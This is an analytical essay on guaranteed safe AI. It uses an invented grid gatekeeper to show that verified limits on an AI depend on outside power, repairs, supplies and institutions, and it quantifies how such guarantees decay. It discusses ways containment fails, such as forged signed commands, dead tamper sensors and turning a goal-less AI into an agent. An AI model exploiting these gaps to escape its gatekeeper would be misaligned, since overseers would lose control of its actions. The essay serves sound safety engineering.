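# Why Verified AI Boundaries Depend on Outside Energy, Repair, Supply and Institutions

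## What a safety guarantee for AI promises and assumes

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that aim to use mathematical proofs to limit what an advanced AI system can do in the world. Engineers describe the system's surroundings mathematically and specify which outcomes are acceptable. An action is allowed only if a computer has checked a proof that, under that description, the outcome will be acceptable, or that the probability of an unacceptable outcome is at most some small value. The approach grew out of formal verification, in which computer scientists prove mathematically that a program meets its specification.

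This approach to AI safety has two founding papers. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that proof is humanity's best tool against a machine cleverer than its makers, because no intelligence, however great, can prove a falsehood. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the wider family of approaches. Seventeen people wrote the second paper, including Tegmark and Omohundro.

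Both papers start from a weakness of testing, which can show that a system fails but gives little evidence that it won't. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that it took a better theory of structures to bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. They hope AI can make the same move from trial and error to calculating in advance.

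### World model, specification, verifier

The definition has three components. The first is a world model, a mathematical description of the AI's environment that can be used to work out the consequences of the AI's actions. It only has to cover what affects safety in that setting. Formally, it is a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A single distribution would not be enough, because some uncertainties have no known probabilities. Engineers may know how often a generator trips, for example, but have no idea how many people will switch on a kettle when a football final goes to penalties. For uncertainties of the second kind, the model lists a range of possible behaviours, and the proof has to hold for all of them.

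A safety specification defines acceptable outcomes in the terms of the world model. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a research programme at the British government funding agency ARIA, gives an example. It requires the chance that somebody comes to harm under the AI's control, who would have been fine had the AI done nothing, to stay below one in ten thousand. Applying this specification requires a definition of "harm", which is difficult to write. Somebody also has to choose the threshold, because mathematics cannot settle it. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to come from collective deliberation about acceptable risk.

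The verifier then checks that the AI system, or a particular output of it, meets the specification in the world model. The approach relies on proofs being easy to check, even when they are extremely hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the Metamath proof language that is about 300 lines of Python and can check proofs from the whole of standard mathematics. An untrusted AI can therefore write the proof, as long as people trust the checker. A verifier can also establish an upper bound on the probability of failure instead of certainty, and for most physical systems that bound is the realistic aim.

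### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple calls the mechanism that uses these components a gatekeeper. AI models help human experts write the world model and the specification, and people audit every change. Another AI model searches for a proof that, under the controller, the chance of an unsafe course of events stays below a chosen limit for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones. A test suite can sample only finitely many of these conditions. A formally verified proof checker accepts or rejects the proof, and the controller goes into service only if the proof is accepted.

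A gatekeeper can also check each action while the system runs. In one arrangement that Dalrymple describes, the verifier must certify before each action that a simple backup controller would very likely still be able to steer the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup controller takes over at once. It can do so because the previous check already covered recovery from the present state. By induction, the system stays within reach of safety whether or not each check passes, and nobody has to prove anything about the inside of the large AI.

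Tegmark and Omohundro apply the same idea to physical devices. Their "provable contract" is a formal rule that secure hardware enforces by checking compliance before a device may act. A drone will not take off, for example, and a DNA synthesiser will not start, without a valid proof or signature. "Meta-contracts" govern how people may create or change the contracts, for instance by fixing a voting procedure. Tegmark and Omohundro write that, to the software running on such hardware, the hardware's guarantees are like laws of physics. The comparison holds only for software. They also concede that an adversary who uses enough energy can probably destroy any hardware, and that if a device erases its own secret keys when someone tampers with it, an attacker can disable it by tampering.

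The hardware, software and procedures that keep an AI's effects within verified limits form a boundary in the sense of a wall around the AI. Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) describes the older notion of "boxing" in much this sense, as confining a system so that it reaches the outside only through restricted output channels. Critch and Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, also use "boundary" for the protected limits of a person or other living thing, such as skin or the fence round a family's yard, which an AI must not cross. Critch formalises these limits as Markov blankets. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple explains that the point of formalising them is to formalise injunctions against doing harm and disrespecting autonomy. This is difficult because some crossings are acceptable. A surgeon cuts a patient's skin with the patient's consent,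 and a system that protected skin too strictly would stop the operation. The protected limits of people therefore belong in the safety specification, among the rules that the wall around the AI is meant to enforce.

### A regional electricity grid

The following example is invented, but it is set in the balancing of electricity grids because Dalrymple names that as a possible early demonstration.

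A company runs the power grid for a region of a few million people. It uses a large AI, far too complicated for anyone to verify, to monitor supply and demand and propose commands, such as raising a gas plant's output, charging a battery or taking a line out of service. The AI has no direct connection to any switch. It sends its proposals to a gatekeeper, a small verified program running on a server in a sealed case. If somebody tries to break into the case, sensors trigger the erasure of the server's signing keys.

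Each proposal must come with a proof that the command keeps every line below its rated load and the grid's frequency close to 50 hertz, and that the backup controller could still recover from the resulting state. If the verifier accepts the proof, the gatekeeper adds a digital signature, a number that only the holder of the secret key can compute and that any receiver can check. Power plants and substations carry out only commands with a valid signature. A runtime monitor compares live measurements with the world model. When the two differ, or when no acceptable proof arrives in time, the backup controller takes over. This is a simple program with fixed rules and its own standing permission to act. It runs the grid safely, though doing so costs more than it would under the AI.

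### If the assumptions hold

Written out, the company's guarantee has this form:

$$A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the system's behaviour in model } M \text{ satisfies specification } S$$

In words, if all the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, the system's behaviour in the world model M meets the specification S. This conditional form was there from the start, in Dalrymple's proposed proof language. That language is built around claims that if some precondition is true of a system at one time, the probability of some later condition lies within a given range.

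Nothing to the right of the arrow is about the actual grid, because M is only a description of it. To apply the proof to the real grid, the company needs further assumptions, such as that real demand stays within the ranges in M and that the program on the server is the one the proof is about. If such an assumption fails, the proof is still valid, but nobody can conclude anything about the grid from it. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that were taken for granted in the proofs.

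Critics of the approach object that proving something about a model does not guarantee that it holds in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be mistaken, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator can then read these assumptions and object to any of them. This seems right, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks testing avoids the problem, since a test result also assumes that future conditions will resemble those in the test. It is less useful to an engineer who accepts the assumptions and wants to know who will keep each one true in ten years.

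### How a vague model can still be right

The guarantee assumes that M describes the grid. The defenders argue that this doesn't require predicting a region's electricity use exactly, which nobody can do. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to the main objections, argues that a model may leave a quantity open within wide limits and still be correct, provided the true value always falls inside them. Such a model, called a sound overapproximation, allows for everything that can happen and for a good deal that can't.

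Suppose one line in the invented grid may carry at most 1,200 megawatts, and the world model predicts a load on it of between 900 and 1,100 at six o'clock this evening. The AI proposes a command that would add 80 megawatts. In the worst case the line would then carry 1,180, which is under the limit, so a proof exists and the gatekeeper releases the command. The AI also proposes an alternative that would add 150. The worst case would then be 1,250, so no proof exists and the gatekeeper refuses. At six o'clock the load turns out to be 1,010, so the alternative would have brought it to 1,160 and done no harm.

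A vague model therefore leads to needless refusals. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges this with an example from biology. Showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell would guarantee that it will not infect people, but the same rule would exclude some useful gene therapies. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every dangerous program and only the dangerous ones, for any non-trivial class of danger that depends on what programs compute. A gatekeeper that judges arbitrary programs and blocks every dangerous one must therefore also refuse some safe ones, however good the engineering. A single grid command is much simpler than an arbitrary program, and needless refusals of such commands come mostly from the width of the ranges, which better data can narrow.

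A wide range of assumed conditions offers no protection once actual conditions fall outside it. Suppose a data centre opens near the line, the load at six o'clock rises to 1,150 megawatts, and nobody updates the model. The proof for the 80-megawatt command still passes with a worst case of 1,180 megawatts, but the line actually carries 1,230.

### What the grid's guarantee takes as given

Ammann wrote *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of the same British programme, after the agency had moved money towards verification tools. Ammann expects that as machines take over proof search and checking, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them. People will have to audit these carefully. The table sorts the twelve main assumptions for the invented grid by the kind of upkeep each one mainly needs. Upkeep is the continuing work that keeps an assumption true.

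| Upkeep | Assumption | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | A1. The gatekeeper's server and the runtime monitor have power. | A blackout that outlasts the batteries |
| Energy | A2. Sensors, substations and the links between them have power. | A dead relay station on the data network |
| Energy | A3. The backup controller has its own power and enough spare generation to steer with. | Reserves sold off on a day of high prices |
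| Repair | A4. The server's chips execute the verified program correctly. | Worn memory that flips bits |
| Repair | A5. Sensors read within their stated error. | A voltage meter that drifts |
| Repair | A6. The tamper sensors work, and the keys really vanish after a break-in. | A flat battery inside the sealed case |
| Repair | A7. The ranges in the world model contain what the grid actually does. | Rooftop solar panels that nobody registered |
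| Supply | A8. Replacement parts match the verified design. | A substitute chip from another maker |
| Supply | A9. Fresh signing keys arrive in time, and nobody can forge a signature. | A leaked key, or a broken signature method |
| Institutions | A10. Staff change the model, the specification or the keys only by the agreed procedure. | A bribe, or a shortcut on a busy night |
| Institutions | A11. The specification still matches what law and public accept as safe. | A new rule on priority for hospitals |
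| Institutions | A12. Every plant and substation obeys only signed commands or the backup controller. | A contractor's remote login that no one removed |

This sorting is rough because some items fit more than one category. A7 is listed under repair because someone has to correct the model, but that person depends on an institution to report new solar panels. Dalrymple says AI might help keep network models up to date as rooftop solar spreads. New keys likewise require both a manufacturer and honest people to install them.

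The assumptions also differ in how easily their failures can be detected. A drifting meter or an unregistered solar farm causes a mismatch between measurements and model, which the runtime monitor has a fair chance of catching before a line overheats. But an attacker with a stolen key can forge commands with valid signatures. The plant obeys them, and the monitor can register only what the grid does afterwards.

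## The argument that no protective boundary sustains itself

Each of the twelve assumptions in the grid company's table stays true only while somebody keeps it true. A sceptic can turn this into a general argument against relying on any engineered boundary. Critics of guaranteed safe AI have mostly defended parts of that argument, but it is easiest to test whole, in five premises:

1. A guarantee protects people only through a physical implementation, such as the gatekeeper's server and the wires that lead from it.
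2. Every such implementation wears out, loses power or goes out of date.
3. Whatever restores it comes from outside the boundary.
4. The proof does not cover the outside suppliers.
5. Extending the proof to cover those suppliers brings in their own suppliers, whom the longer proof does not cover either.

The conclusion is that the guarantee depends on continued cooperation from outside suppliers. Suppliers here include the power company and the battery maker, as well as the people who install keys and the regulator who keeps the rules up to date.

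### Proofs about software and the machine that runs it

Hardly anyone disputes that a guarantee needs a physical implementation. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express the point as a formula for cyber-physical systems, meaning robots, power grids and other equipment under software control:

$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \wedge (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G)$$

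The model is m, the data used to build it is x, and Ĝ is the guarantee engineers have proved about them. The real system is w, its environment is e, and u stands for m, x, w and e together. Everything to the right of the arrow in the grid company's guarantee concerned the model, whereas G concerns the real grid. A is what must be true of the real equipment, in the conditions it meets, to get from Ĝ to G.

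Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, uses a Mars landing to show how much a proof about software can leave out. Before NASA's Perseverance rover landed in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to establish that bugs in the landing software would not make it fail. The result did not cover the landing itself, a short circuit or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributed roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for proving things about deployed machines. At best, Dickson expects guarantees about rough approximations of an AI's behaviour over short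 periods.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a related complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. There are gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and physical reality, and each is hard to close. A proof relative to a world model doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on asking directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but objects to over-claiming.

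Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both describe a gap that exists when operators first switch the system on. According to the upkeep argument, a gap can also reopen after engineers close it.

### Barriers that need almost no upkeep

Every physical implementation decays, but some protections need so little upkeep that this hardly matters. If a laboratory deletes the only copy of an AI's weights, the numbers that training produced, they stay deleted with the power off. A computer in a sealed mine, with no cable or radio, cannot open a valve in a city 500 kilometres away, and the rock around it needs no power or updates. These are passive barriers, which work without power or action, whereas the gatekeeper is an active barrier, which somebody must power or operate. Passive barriers also have limits. Deletion protects people only until somebody trains a similar model, and the mine protects them only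 until somebody runs a cable down it.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a gatekeeper for AI agents called the Airlock. It carries out an agent's request only if the agent supplies a proof that the action respects an agreed contract, such as a spending limit. The Airlock reserves money for each payment before issuing it. After the contract closes, those reservations still limit later charges even if the Airlock is no longer running, so this protection no longer requires the Airlock's upkeep. It still depends on the payment provider keeping to its limits and on nobody being able to issue new instructions.

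A granite barrier stops safe commands along with dangerous ones. People want guaranteed safe AI that they can use, so the boundary has to let some outputs through and block others. Most of the grid gatekeeper's upkeep comes from this selectivity, which requires power, working sensors and an up-to-date model.

Simple physical limits are a partial exception. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes hardware bounds on a machine's speed, force and reach that hold whatever its software does, much as a circuit breaker trips on current. A robot arm with a mechanical stop can still do useful work, and the stop has few parts to maintain. Young does not discuss upkeep, though, and a breaker that nobody has tested for twenty years may stick. A bigger problem for a grid is that a breaker responds only to the current in its own line. When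 it trips, the load moves to neighbouring lines and may overload them. Keeping a whole network within its limits takes simultaneous measurements from many places and a model that somebody updates.

A protective boundary can go out of date without physically decaying. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes contracts with probability bounds for agents built on language models. It treats the language model as a fixed black box, so engineers have to re-estimate the bounds whenever the model changes. The paper acknowledges the open problem of making such contracts degrade gracefully as the conditions of use gradually change.

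The means of restoration can lie inside the boundary for a while. No technician could reach Perseverance on its way to Mars, and the landing system needed none because it had to last only about seven months. The grid company could seal spare chips and charged batteries inside the server's case, but these would eventually run out. A solar panel on the roof would do better, but it exposes a weak step in the argument, because sunlight comes from outside without anyone having to agree to send it. The conclusion is about outside *cooperation*, which follows only if the boundary needs something from people who might stop providing it. The grid's boundary does, since people supply its chips, keys and repairs.

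### Suppliers as stated conditions

Proofs about a protective boundary normally leave out the things the boundary depends on. *Containment Verification* (2026) offers guarantees about an AI agent whose outside effects all pass through a verified interface. The theorem does not cover hardware faults or flaws in the operating system's kernel unless that interface mediates them, and the paper describes the gap between its formal model and how real hardware behaves as a standard limitation of all formal verification.

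Engineers also often fail to write down what they have left out. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, and report that researchers rarely state assumptions in a precise, testable form. They sorted the assumptions into fourteen types, with 53.8% of the labels concerning modelling and 8.5% concerning sensing and perception. None of the types is about power, repair or the supply of parts; the nearest covers faults and tampering. This is partly because they excluded security research, and because readers don't expect articles on control theory to discuss parts suppliers. Still, a regulator who read only the proofs in these papers would learn little about what upkeep the systems need.

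An engineer who can't prove anything about a supplier can still make the proof depend on the supplier's performance. One paper in the survey, by Yang, proves a controller safe provided at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing. Suppose that k is 3 and m is 10 for the voltage readings on the invented grid. The relay stations that carry the readings may lose power for reasons the proof doesn't cover. But a short program can count the missing readings, and the company can send a repair crew when two of the last ten are missing, while the condition still holds. The proof sets a limit on how much unreliability the boundary can tolerate, even though it doesn't cover the firm that makes the relay batteries.

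Ciliberto and colleagues also identify who is responsible for each assumption. Their safety theorem holds for any agent, however hostile, but only while the host computer and outside services keep behaving as the engineers assumed.

All of this works for conditions that somebody can measure, but no instrument can show that nobody has copied a key. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note on work by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, gives two more examples of conditions that can't be measured. Bengio's group proved an upper bound on the probability that an AI's action does harm, assuming that the true theory of the world is among those the AI considers. If it isn't, the bound fails altogether. The group's wider proposal also relies on an AI that has no goals of its own, and no theorem about the AI's training can show that nobody will later attach software that turns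 it into an agent. The note classes this second condition as a governance commitment, not a property of the artefact. A company can write such a condition down, but it has to rely on people to keep it.

### Where the regress stops

The obvious response is to extend the proof down to physics. Dalrymple and colleagues, following Tegmark and Omohundro, describe a hierarchy of verified systems that does this. At the bottom are simple sensors, memory devices and processors with physics-based proofs that they meet their specifications, including a protocol that reveals failure or tampering. Engineers combine these into larger systems. Verifying a large system means verifying its parts, then the parts of those parts, down to the laws of physics, which no one has to supply.

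Upkeep, however, depends on things outside the verified system. A proof that a processor meets its specification does not show who will supply its replacement. Suppose the grid company extends its model to include the batteries behind the gatekeeper's server, and proves that they last eight hours. Batteries wear out, so the company adds the factory that makes the replacements. The factory needs lithium, workers and electricity, and if it is in the same region, its electricity comes from the grid that the gatekeeper controls. Because an economy is finite, the chain of suppliers eventually forms loops, in which each part needs the others to be working already.

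Extending the proof in this direction also applies it to problems it suits poorly. Ammann's reply to the critics, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, where the law of large numbers does not smooth out their differences. That law helps predict how much electricity three million people will use, but not whether the one technician who knows how to install the keys will resign in March. Adding a fallback does not avoid the problem either. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of systems that authorise machines' actions as they run, points out that a safe stop, a handover to a human and a backup controller each have their own validity conditions.

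But the company can make its battery supply much more reliable by buying from more than one maker, even without knowing everything about its suppliers' suppliers. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if two redundant components each fail with probability at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability at most 1/n². If two battery makers each have a 1/100 chance of missing a year's delivery, and their failures are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1/10,000. If a lithium shortage that stops both makers has a probability of 1/500 a year, though, the risk that both miss the delivery is at least twenty times higher. The company has to look at least one step further along the supply chain to find out whether its suppliers are independent.

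With a year's supply in stock, the company needs to assume only that some maker will deliver within the year, rather than that a particular maker will always deliver.

The company can accept a battery from a maker that nobody trusts if it tests the battery, just as the gatekeeper can accept a proof from an AI that nobody trusts because the verifier checks it. Testing protects against bad supplies but not missing ones, because a test can't make the maker deliver. Some supplies are also very hard to test. Dickson asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof, and concludes that guarantees about deployed machines would need intensive, continuous physical inspection. The company would then depend on the inspectors as suppliers too.

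The regress therefore stops early for batteries. It is much harder to stop for a regulator, because most countries have only one for each industry and cannot keep a spare.

### Wrong specifications, flawed proofs and attacks

A boundary can fail because of an error in its specification, which maintenance would not correct. Suppose the grid's specification limits the load on every line but omits the voltage at hospitals. Even if every part works and every assumption holds, the AI could still lower the voltage at a hospital until equipment there stops.

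Most of Young's paper is about errors of this kind. Young represents the truth about which outcomes are harmful as a random variable O. Its entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how much there is to know about it. The specification is another variable, I. Because harm is external to the specification, Young argues, the specification always carries less information about harm than there is to know, wherever harm is ambiguous or depends on context:

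$$I(O;I) < H(O)$$

Young also proves that a simplified version of checking whether a statement correctly describes its own meaning is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Both results limit what people can specify and check. They would apply equally to a machine that never wore out, so they neither support nor weaken the upkeep argument.

A flaw in the proof, such as an invalid step accepted because of a bug in the proof checker, is a different fault. It is there from the start, and once someone repairs it, it stays repaired.

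The assumptions behind a boundary can become false because someone attacks them or because upkeep lapses. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) makes this distinction in its threat model, which covers conditions that go stale by accident after maintenance and excludes deceptive models and hostile administrators. But neglect makes attacks easier. If the battery powering a server's tamper sensors is flat, a thief can open the case without triggering the erasure of the keys.

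A rough test for dependence is to imagine that the specification is right, the proof is sound and everyone involved is honest, but that they all then stop working. Any failure after that comes from lack of upkeep. This includes the failure of a specification that a new law has made obsolete, although it looks just like an error when it happens.

### Three claims about dependence

A defender of guaranteed safe AI can fairly object that the argument, if it shows anything, applies to all technology. Hospitals need water and lifts need inspectors, and nobody concludes that hospitals and lifts don't work. This objection answers the claim that protective boundaries depend on their surroundings, but it does not answer the claims that this dependence is a safety risk or that it defeats the guarantee.

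A simple inequality shows what each claim needs. Let ε be the proof's upper bound on the probability of harm in a year when all the assumptions hold. Let δᵢ be the probability that assumption Aᵢ fails during the year, and hᵢ the probability of harm if it does. Then:

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i h_i$$

Dependence exists if at least one δᵢ grows when upkeep stops. This is true of any boundary remotely like the grid's, and it is close to trivial.

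Dependence is a safety risk only if the corresponding hᵢ is also well above zero, and showing this requires evidence about how the boundary behaves when its upkeep stops. If a dead battery makes the boundary fail closed, blocking the AI's actions, and the backup controller takes over, the company loses little besides money. But people could die if the boundary fails open and lets commands through unchecked.

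The guarantee fails only if the total risk exceeds what people have agreed to accept, or is so uncertain that nobody can put a limit on it. Suppose the regulator tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious overload each year, and the proof gives an ε of 1 in 10,000. Each of the twelve assumptions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and one failure in ten leads to an overload. Together the assumptions add 12 in 10,000, which brings the total to 13 in 10,000, so the company cannot show that it meets the limit. If better maintenance halves the failures, the total falls to 7 in 10,000, and the company can show that it meets the limit without changing the proof. Somebody who thinks that a single lapse would be fatal will not accept any such limit. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* summarises the argument of the philosopher Forrest Landry, who holds that a barrier against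 advanced AI must be perfect for ever.

Ammann replies to the claim that the assumptions defeat the guarantee. Every safety strategy rests on assumptions, and this one states them. Ammann adds that it isn't clear that this one needs more assumptions, or more doubtful ones. Ammann also rejects the choice between complete certainty and mere estimates, since a proved upper bound of 1% is still a guarantee. This is a good answer to Dickson, who takes the advocates to be promising failure rates of zero, which they couldn't guarantee if even one assumption might fail and do harm.

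Hatfield-Dodds responded in a comment beneath the same reply that planning for runtime monitoring makes good sense, but that anyone who really believed in the guarantee would have no use for it. This is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", but it seems wrong as a point about engineering. A runtime monitor checks for signs that the theorem's assumptions have failed, not whether the proof is correct, so anyone who relies on a conditional guarantee has good reason to want one.

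Ammann's reply does not supply values for δᵢ, and some are much easier to find than others. Manufacturers keep failure records for batteries and memory chips, but no record gives a reliable frequency for a mathematician breaking a signature method next year or a regulator losing its budget. If nobody can put an upper bound on the chance that one such assumption fails, or on the harm that would follow, then nobody can put one on the sum. The claim that dependence defeats the guarantee is therefore strongest for keys and institutions, and weaker for power and spare parts.

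## How long a guarantee lasts and what renewing it does

Where failure records exist, an engineer can calculate how long a guarantee is likely to last. Suppose that ten of the grid company's assumptions each fail at a constant rate of 1% a year, that the failures are independent, and that nobody repairs anything. If assumption i fails at rate λᵢ, the probability that all n of them hold until time T is

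$$P(\text{all hold until } T) = e^{-(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_n)\,T}$$

The rates are added together because any of the assumptions could be the first to fail. Auburn University's *INSY 7380 Reference* proves the same result for machines that need all their parts to work. Here the rates total 0.1 a year. The chance that all ten assumptions still hold is about 90% after one year, 61% after five and 37% after ten. To have 90% confidence for ten years instead of one, the company would have to cut every rate to a tenth of its current value.

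These figures describe the life of the guarantee, not of the grid, which may run safely for years after an assumption fails.

A constant failure rate means that a ten-year-old part is no more likely to fail this year than a new one, which is wrong for batteries. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review, describes alternatives such as a "bathtub" curve, where the rate is high at first, then low, then high again. No failure rate, constant or varying, describes design errors well. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause that only a change to the design or its documentation can remove. The calculation therefore works for worn memory and drifting meters, but not for a mistake in the specification.

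### Failures with a common cause

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because one blackout could disable the gatekeeper's server, the relay stations and the backup controller at once. Shared failures like this make the 37% too pessimistic. If the ten assumptions only ever failed together, at 1% a year, the chance that all of them held for ten years would be 90%.

Backups protect less when a single cause can disable them all, as with the lithium shortage that stops both battery makers. *Product Rule*, a page in the software company PTC's reliability manual, explains that when parts tend to fail together, a system that needs all of them is more reliable than a calculation that assumes independent failures suggests, while a system that relies on spares is less reliable.

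In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand describe a system with three identical components, two of which must work. Each component develops hidden faults at a rate of one per million hours, and technicians test it once a year. If a tenth of the faults come from causes that disable all three components at once, those faults account for about seven-eighths of the time the system is broken, so a fourth component would hardly help. Lundteigen and Rausand also advise engineers to count a shared power supply as a separate part that the whole system needs.

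A second AI that checks the first one's work may miss the same mistakes, especially if both are copies of the same model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 18,000 trials in which one AI agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 90% of the trials in which either did. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap, but choosing one from another company did not reduce it significantly further. *GURU* (2026), a design for automating safety-critical engineering, cites similar experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about common-cause failure is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. The grid company's backup controller should therefore share neither its software nor its power supply with the gatekeeper.

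### Testing at intervals

A safeguard that people seldom need can break without anyone noticing. For example, a dead tamper sensor in the server's case looks the same as a working one that has detected no tampering. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from the British safety regulator, explains that the probability of such a hidden fault keeps growing until a test reveals it and someone repairs it.

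Suppose faults appear at a rate λ and technicians test the safeguard every τ years. On average a fault appears midway between two tests, so it lasts for half the interval. The average share of time for which the safeguard is silently broken is therefore

$$\text{share of time broken} \approx \frac{\lambda \tau}{2}$$

This holds when λτ is small, the tests find every fault, and a quick repair makes the safeguard as good as new. At a total rate of 0.1 a year, the share is 5% with yearly tests and about 0.4% with monthly tests, which require twelve times as much testing.

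At 0.1 faults a year, the company should expect about one fault per decade however often it tests. Over that decade, the safeguard will be broken for about six months with yearly tests, or about fifteen days with monthly tests.

Whether shorter gaps are good enough depends on how often people need the safeguard. Lundteigen and Rausand recommend this measure for safeguards needed less than once a year. A thief who tries to open the server's case once in twenty years will probably miss a fifteen-day gap, unless the thief can tell when the sensors are dead. But the gatekeeper handles commands all day. If it starts releasing commands without valid proofs, one of them may overload a line long before the next monthly test, so making such faults rarer matters more for the gatekeeper than finding them sooner.

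Real tests also miss some faults. HSE notes that technicians cannot test some components, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, without destroying them. The grid company has the same problem with its signing keys, because fully testing the erasure mechanism erases the keys. Faults that the tests miss remain until somebody restores the equipment to as-new condition. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop on the international standard for electronic safety systems, works through an example with pressure sensors and shutdown valves. If yearly tests find every hidden fault, the system reduces risk by a factor of 717. If they find between 85% and 98% of hidden faults, depending on the part, the factor falls to 295.

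Missed faults can cancel the benefit of frequent testing. Suppose the grid company tests monthly, but the tests can reveal only 90% of faults, and it replaces the equipment every ten years. If faults occur at a total rate of 0.1 a year, detectable faults leave the safeguard broken for about 0.4% of the time, and undetectable ones for about 5%. The company would do slightly better with perfect tests once a year.

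Testing too often can do harm. If each test switches the safeguard off for four hours while the AI keeps running, the safeguard is broken or off about 1% of the time with monthly tests and about 2.5% with weekly ones. The company can avoid this by handing the grid to the backup controller during tests.

### Risk that adds up to a finite total

Landry's demand for a barrier that is perfect for ever needs a different calculation. Repairs don't help if a single failure is irreversible, so what counts here is r(t), the yearly rate of irreversible disaster at time t. The probability that it never happens is

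$$P(\text{never}) = e^{-\int_0^\infty r(t)\,dt}$$

If r stays constant, the integral is infinite and the probability is zero, however small r is. If r falls fast enough for the integral to be finite, the probability is positive.

Suppose the rate starts at 1% a year and falls smoothly, halving every decade. Its integral over all time is 0.01 × 10/ln 2, or about 0.144, which gives an 87% chance of surviving forever. If the rate instead halves in one step at the end of each decade, the chance is 82%. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 37%, and that of surviving a thousand years is less than 1 in 20,000.

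Even if each hazard is less likely than the last, the chance of surviving them all can be zero. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) considers an endless series of hazards with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving the first is 1/2, and the chance of surviving the first two is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. After n hazards it is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero because the sum of the hazard probabilities grows without limit.

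If its yearly risk halves every decade, a barrier can carry some risk in every year and still have a good chance of never failing, which answers Landry. Halving the risk takes continual improvement, because restoring parts to as-new condition only stops it from rising. After a century, the yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 100,000, and nobody could confirm that figure by waiting for failures.

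*Survival Strategies* (2008) gives a small example of what a converging risk requires, using data copied onto several hard drives and lost only if all the drives fail in the same year. Suppose each drive has an even chance of failing in any year, and the owner starts with one, replaces any that fail and adds another every year. The data then have a 29% chance of lasting for ever, provided that the owner never stops buying more drives each year and nothing ever destroys them all together.

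Some common causes, such as wars, may never become rarer. If they add a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year to the risk that halves every decade, the chance of surviving for ever is zero again, but the chance of surviving a thousand years is still about 78%. Over any period that people plan for, the size of the risk matters more than whether its sum over all future years converges.

### Guarantees that expire

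The company could also make the guarantee expire, much as a website's security certificate does. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a finite period. If it has not passed verification for redeployment by then, it would shut down or move to a safe mode. Verification is easier over a short period because the proof has to cover fewer possible changes in the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that guarantees could therefore be useful even if they only ever covered short periods, but acknowledges that a shorter period also leaves less time to verify the next deployment.

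Without an expiry date on its guarantee, a neglected gatekeeper keeps releasing commands while its assumptions fail. But if the grid's guarantee lasts a week, neglect takes the AI out of service within a week, provided the clock and the switch that disconnects the AI still work. The boundary then fails closed when people miss a renewal, which weakens the claim that dependence on outside support is a safety risk.

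The company still depends on outsiders, and it must now renew the guarantee every week, which is about 520 times in a decade. If each renewal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly approving an unsafe system, the chance of at least one such mistake over the decade is about 5%.

A renewal is also only as reliable as the inspection behind it. If the company runs the verifier again on the same proof and the same assumptions, it will get the same answer even if half the meters have drifted, so inspectors have to check the meters, the keys and the world model again. Renewal is therefore another form of periodic testing, and inspectors can miss faults just as technicians can.

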